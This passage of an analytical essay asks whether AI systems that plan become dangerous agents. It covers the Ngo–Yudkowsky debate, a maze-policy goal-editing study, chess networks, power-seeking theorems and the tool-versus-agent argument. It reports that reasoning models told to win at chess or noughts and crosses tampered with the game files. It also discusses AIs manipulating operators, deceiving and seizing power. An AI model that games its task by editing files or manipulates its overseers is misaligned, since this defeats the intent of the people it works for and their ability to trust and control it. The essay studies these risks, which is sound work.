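Alexander illustrated the danger with an imaginary GPT-∞, a text predictor like GPT-3 but perfect at its job. Someone could ask it to complete a paper that solves the problem of controlling AI, or to describe what a malevolent superintelligence would do in the present circumstances. To answer the second request correctly, it would need an accurate model of such an agent, and Alexander thought it would only have to connect that model to its output to become one. He feared that training might make the connection by accident if it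 earned more reward. He was convinced that this could happen but could not say whether the chance was 50 or 99 per cent.

An essay from Conjecture gives a reason to doubt part of this. A predictor that can simulate an agent is not that agent, just as the laws of physics govern both goal-directed animals and rocks but have no goals themselves. This is a good answer to the suggestion that GPT-∞ would already be malevolent, but the distinction would not protect anyone who asked for the malevolent agent's plan and then followed it.

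### Drives that narrow training may not supply

Ngo accepted that the method might matter little in the limit of very advanced systems. He asked whether training could make a system just capable enough to do research beyond human ability spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system which designs molecular machines and spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. He also doubted that the system would divide its thinking into the parts that people consider good and bad.

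Ngo suggested limiting the system to short, general descriptions of plans. Yudkowsky thought the danger depended on how hard a plan was to find, not on its length. A program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" is safe but not useful.

Yudkowsky is right that a system is not much safer just because planning takes up a small share of its thinking time. Ngo's stronger argument is about where the urge to manipulate people would come from. Humans evolved by surviving among rivals, and Ngo attributed their pursuit of goals to emotions and rewards that evolution had built in. He thought people without these would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. A network that answers questions gains little from long-term memory, self-awareness or persistence, so training may never produce them.

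He added that genes pass on very little of what parents know, so each person has to learn about the world from scratch. He called this the genomic bottleneck and thought it had made humans more agentic, whereas a trained network can store its knowledge directly. A commenter on the published exchange doubted that genome size is a real constraint, since most of the genome is junk. Another replied that useful genes, unlike junk, have to be maintained against mutations, so their number could still be limited.

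Yudkowsky agreed about the bottleneck and the differences in training, but not that they would keep an AI safe. In his account, early humans became clever enough to gain an advantage by outwitting one another. Selection then favoured the ability to model other people, which individuals could also apply to themselves, and this made their intelligence more general. The environment and the criterion of success stayed the same. Ngo proposed asking how much extra reward a system that designs molecular machines would get from modelling humans, compared with getting better at its job. Yudkowsky objected that people developed nuclear power even though their ancestors had never benefited from power stations.

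By Ngo's measure, a chess network trained by self-play gains nothing from modelling humans, because its training involves no human players. Maia, which learns to imitate human players, has more to gain, but only from predicting their moves. The result is much less reassuring for language models, whose training text is full of people persuading and deceiving one another.

In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo (2022) argued that realistic training could plausibly give advanced AI systems goals that people would find very undesirable.

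### A target that researchers can move

If planning always required a separate goal, researchers might hope to find it in a network and replace it. The best-known attempt, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), studied a 15-layer convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes moved the mouse to the cheese and sometimes toward the top-right corner.

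The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. Using only three distances, they predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the length of the path, which would be odd if the network's behaviour depended only on path length. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

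About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels track where the cheese is. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The replacement changed the network's most likely move at the fork between the routes in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

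They then changed just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, setting it to a high value at a chosen place in one of these channels. The network often went there instead of to the real cheese. On small mazes without cheese, the average probability of each step along the direct route to the chosen place was 0.647. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695, and placing real cheese there raised it further, so the network must also track cheese in other ways. It was harder to steer the network to places far from its usual route to the corner.

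The experiment shows that a network can represent a target separately enough for researchers to change its represented location. But the edits may have given the network a false belief about where the cheese was rather than a new desire. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the activity associated with cheese often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing it. Replacing the goal in a stronger sense would mean, for instance, making the network avoid cheese or visit every dead end. The edits also did not remove the network's tendency to head for the corner.

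The researchers also did not test whether the network plans its route, so it may have a movable target without look-ahead. Leela's network does look ahead, but no one has found a goal in it that could be replaced. Sandmann and colleagues made Leela play more boldly by editing its activity, but it still played to win.

The goal of a complete chess engine is easy to replace. If a programmer counted losses as wins and reversed the network's estimates, the tree search would look for ways to lose, on the assumption that the opponent was also trying to lose. The engine combines a powerful search with an explicit, replaceable goal, but it is still a tool.

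Planning therefore implies a goal only in the thin sense that something has to make one line better than another, not a separate goal that the system would pursue by any available means. Observers can rarely tell from a system's behaviour which goal it has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that behaviour can identify a goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the system pursues the goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Soares expected that a very capable AI might eventually become orderly enough to have something like a goal slot, but would by then not let anyone change it.

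### From the board to everything else

Early in the exchange, Ngo distinguished solving intellectual problems from achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every AI output has effects in the world. Alex Turner, who co-wrote the maze study, replied in a comment that what a system thinks about still matters. He argued that a Pac-Man agent also affects the world, but even its best possible play is harmless. He was concerned with when a system starts considering situations in which harming people would help it succeed.

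Leela's look-ahead is far from that point. It covers only moves on a board and cannot represent an opponent's mood or the computer it runs on, so extending it would only improve Leela's chess.

*Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse that learns that the ice is slippery will take another route. If the rules of chess changed so that knights moved three squares in a straight line, Leela's network would go on choosing moves suited to the old rules until someone retrained it. The complete engine would adapt somewhat better, because its search program could apply the new rules, although the network would guide the search poorly. The training process would adapt best. By this standard, the network is the least agent-like of the three, even though it contains the learned look-ahead.

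Turner gives a related warning in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*. Researchers in reinforcement learning routinely call whatever they have trained an agent, when they should first find out whether it is one. Turner prefers the neutral term "policy".

When Ngo asked what separates a chess player from a system that could colonise galaxies, Yudkowsky named generality across domains, which comes from learning new domains. He did not claim that planning in chess would spread by itself. He also considered whether an AI might design molecular machines as a beaver builds dams, using specialised abilities without ever understanding the wider situation. He answered "Perhaps, but not by default", and counted this possibility among the more plausible miracles that might save people.

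Trained networks provide little evidence that narrow planning develops into general planning. The Sokoban network plans only for boxes and its own movements, and language models seem to prepare rhymes and articles by different mechanisms. These networks are small or their tasks are simple, so the results do not rule out the shared patterns that Yudkowsky expected from harder and more varied tasks. But general planning in today's systems seems to come from general training, with no sign that it grew out of planning for a single game.

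| System | Evidence of planning | Can someone replace its goal? | What its plans can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete chess engine | A hand-written search | Yes, by editing the program | Chess moves |
| Leela's network alone | Look-ahead in forced lines | Nobody has shown this | Chess moves |
| Sokoban network | Routes that the network revises | Only the routes, so far | Boxes and the player |
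| Maze network | Not tested | Partly, by moving the target | Places in a maze |
| Reasoning language model | Plans written as text | Often, by giving new instructions | Anything it can describe, including its own surroundings |

The distinction in the last row matters in practice. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some reasoning models tampered with the game when told to win at chess. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) reports similar behaviour in models given a game of noughts and crosses and access to its files, most often editing the file that stored the board.

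Leela is very strong at chess but cannot represent cheating. The language models had a wider range of actions and could represent files. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the danger lies in the work, if "the work" includes the actions available. For a system that can edit files, "win" is a different task from the one Leela faces. But the tampering does not require a drive that lasts beyond the game, since an instruction to win and a broad idea of how to do so would be enough.

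### Why people turn tools into agents

A general planner could still do nothing but answer questions. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in the essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" that agents would outcompete such tools. A person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so users gain by letting the system act for itself. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run.

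Chess engines illustrate the second advantage. A tree search decides which line to examine next, and this greatly improves play. Those decisions concern only the engine's own calculations and bring it no closer to pursuing anything beyond the board. Choosing what to compute can therefore make a system more capable without making it an agent in the worrying sense. Gwern's economic argument is more serious because it requires no change inside the system.

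The computer scientist Boaz Barak separated intelligence from agency in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). A person using a forklift can be stronger than an athlete who carries 300 kilograms unaided, so strength can belong to a person and a machine together. In Barak's view, a GPT model is a general problem-solver that can similarly lend intelligence to any agent, human or artificial, without being an agent itself. If many agents can use the same model, he expects a world of many competing agents to be more likely than one dominated by a single AI, though he adds that such a world might not be safer.

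In his reply to Gwern's essay, Barak did not deny that people would build agents, but he argued that most of the agents' intelligence would come from predicting fixed data. He said nobody could make trillions of training adjustments by having a model act and wait for a reward. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind a model such as GPT-3.5 went into prediction, and the rest into a light adapter that turned the predictor into a chatbot.

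AlphaZero is a counterexample to the general claim, since it learned chess from games it could simulate quickly, with no fixed dataset. Language models have since gained much of their skill at long problems in a similar way, through reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Barak's argument still has force where rewards are slow or expensive to obtain, as in running a company. But the adapter, the part that trains a model to achieve results, now contributes much more than it did in 2023.

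An agent can pursue outcomes without being ruthless. A contributor to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* imagined asking a robot run by a language model to fill a cauldron, and thought it would use common sense, avoid flooding the room, and stop if asked. The contributor also allowed that a model might learn deception from its training text and deceive without being told to.

The usual reason to expect worse is that power helps with almost any goal. Turner and others have proved theorems of this kind. Roughly, if turning right leaves open 500 times as many options as turning left, then turning right is better for at least 500 times as many possible goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes that such results support the fear of AI systems seizing power. One difficulty is that training does not pick goals at random from all the possible ones. Another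 is that the "options" are only those within the system's domain. For example, avoiding early checkmate helps a chess player with almost any aim, but it gives the player power only within the game.

A general planner could therefore easily come to pursue outcomes in the world, but it would not necessarily do so. Ngo conceded in a later forum discussion that more agentic systems would do most tasks better, but he denied that a system must be highly agentic to do them very well. He was therefore unsure whether selecting for performance would produce highly agentic systems. That is a reasonable view of training alone, but it is less reassuring about developers, who can give a general planner a goal, access to a computer and permission to keep going.
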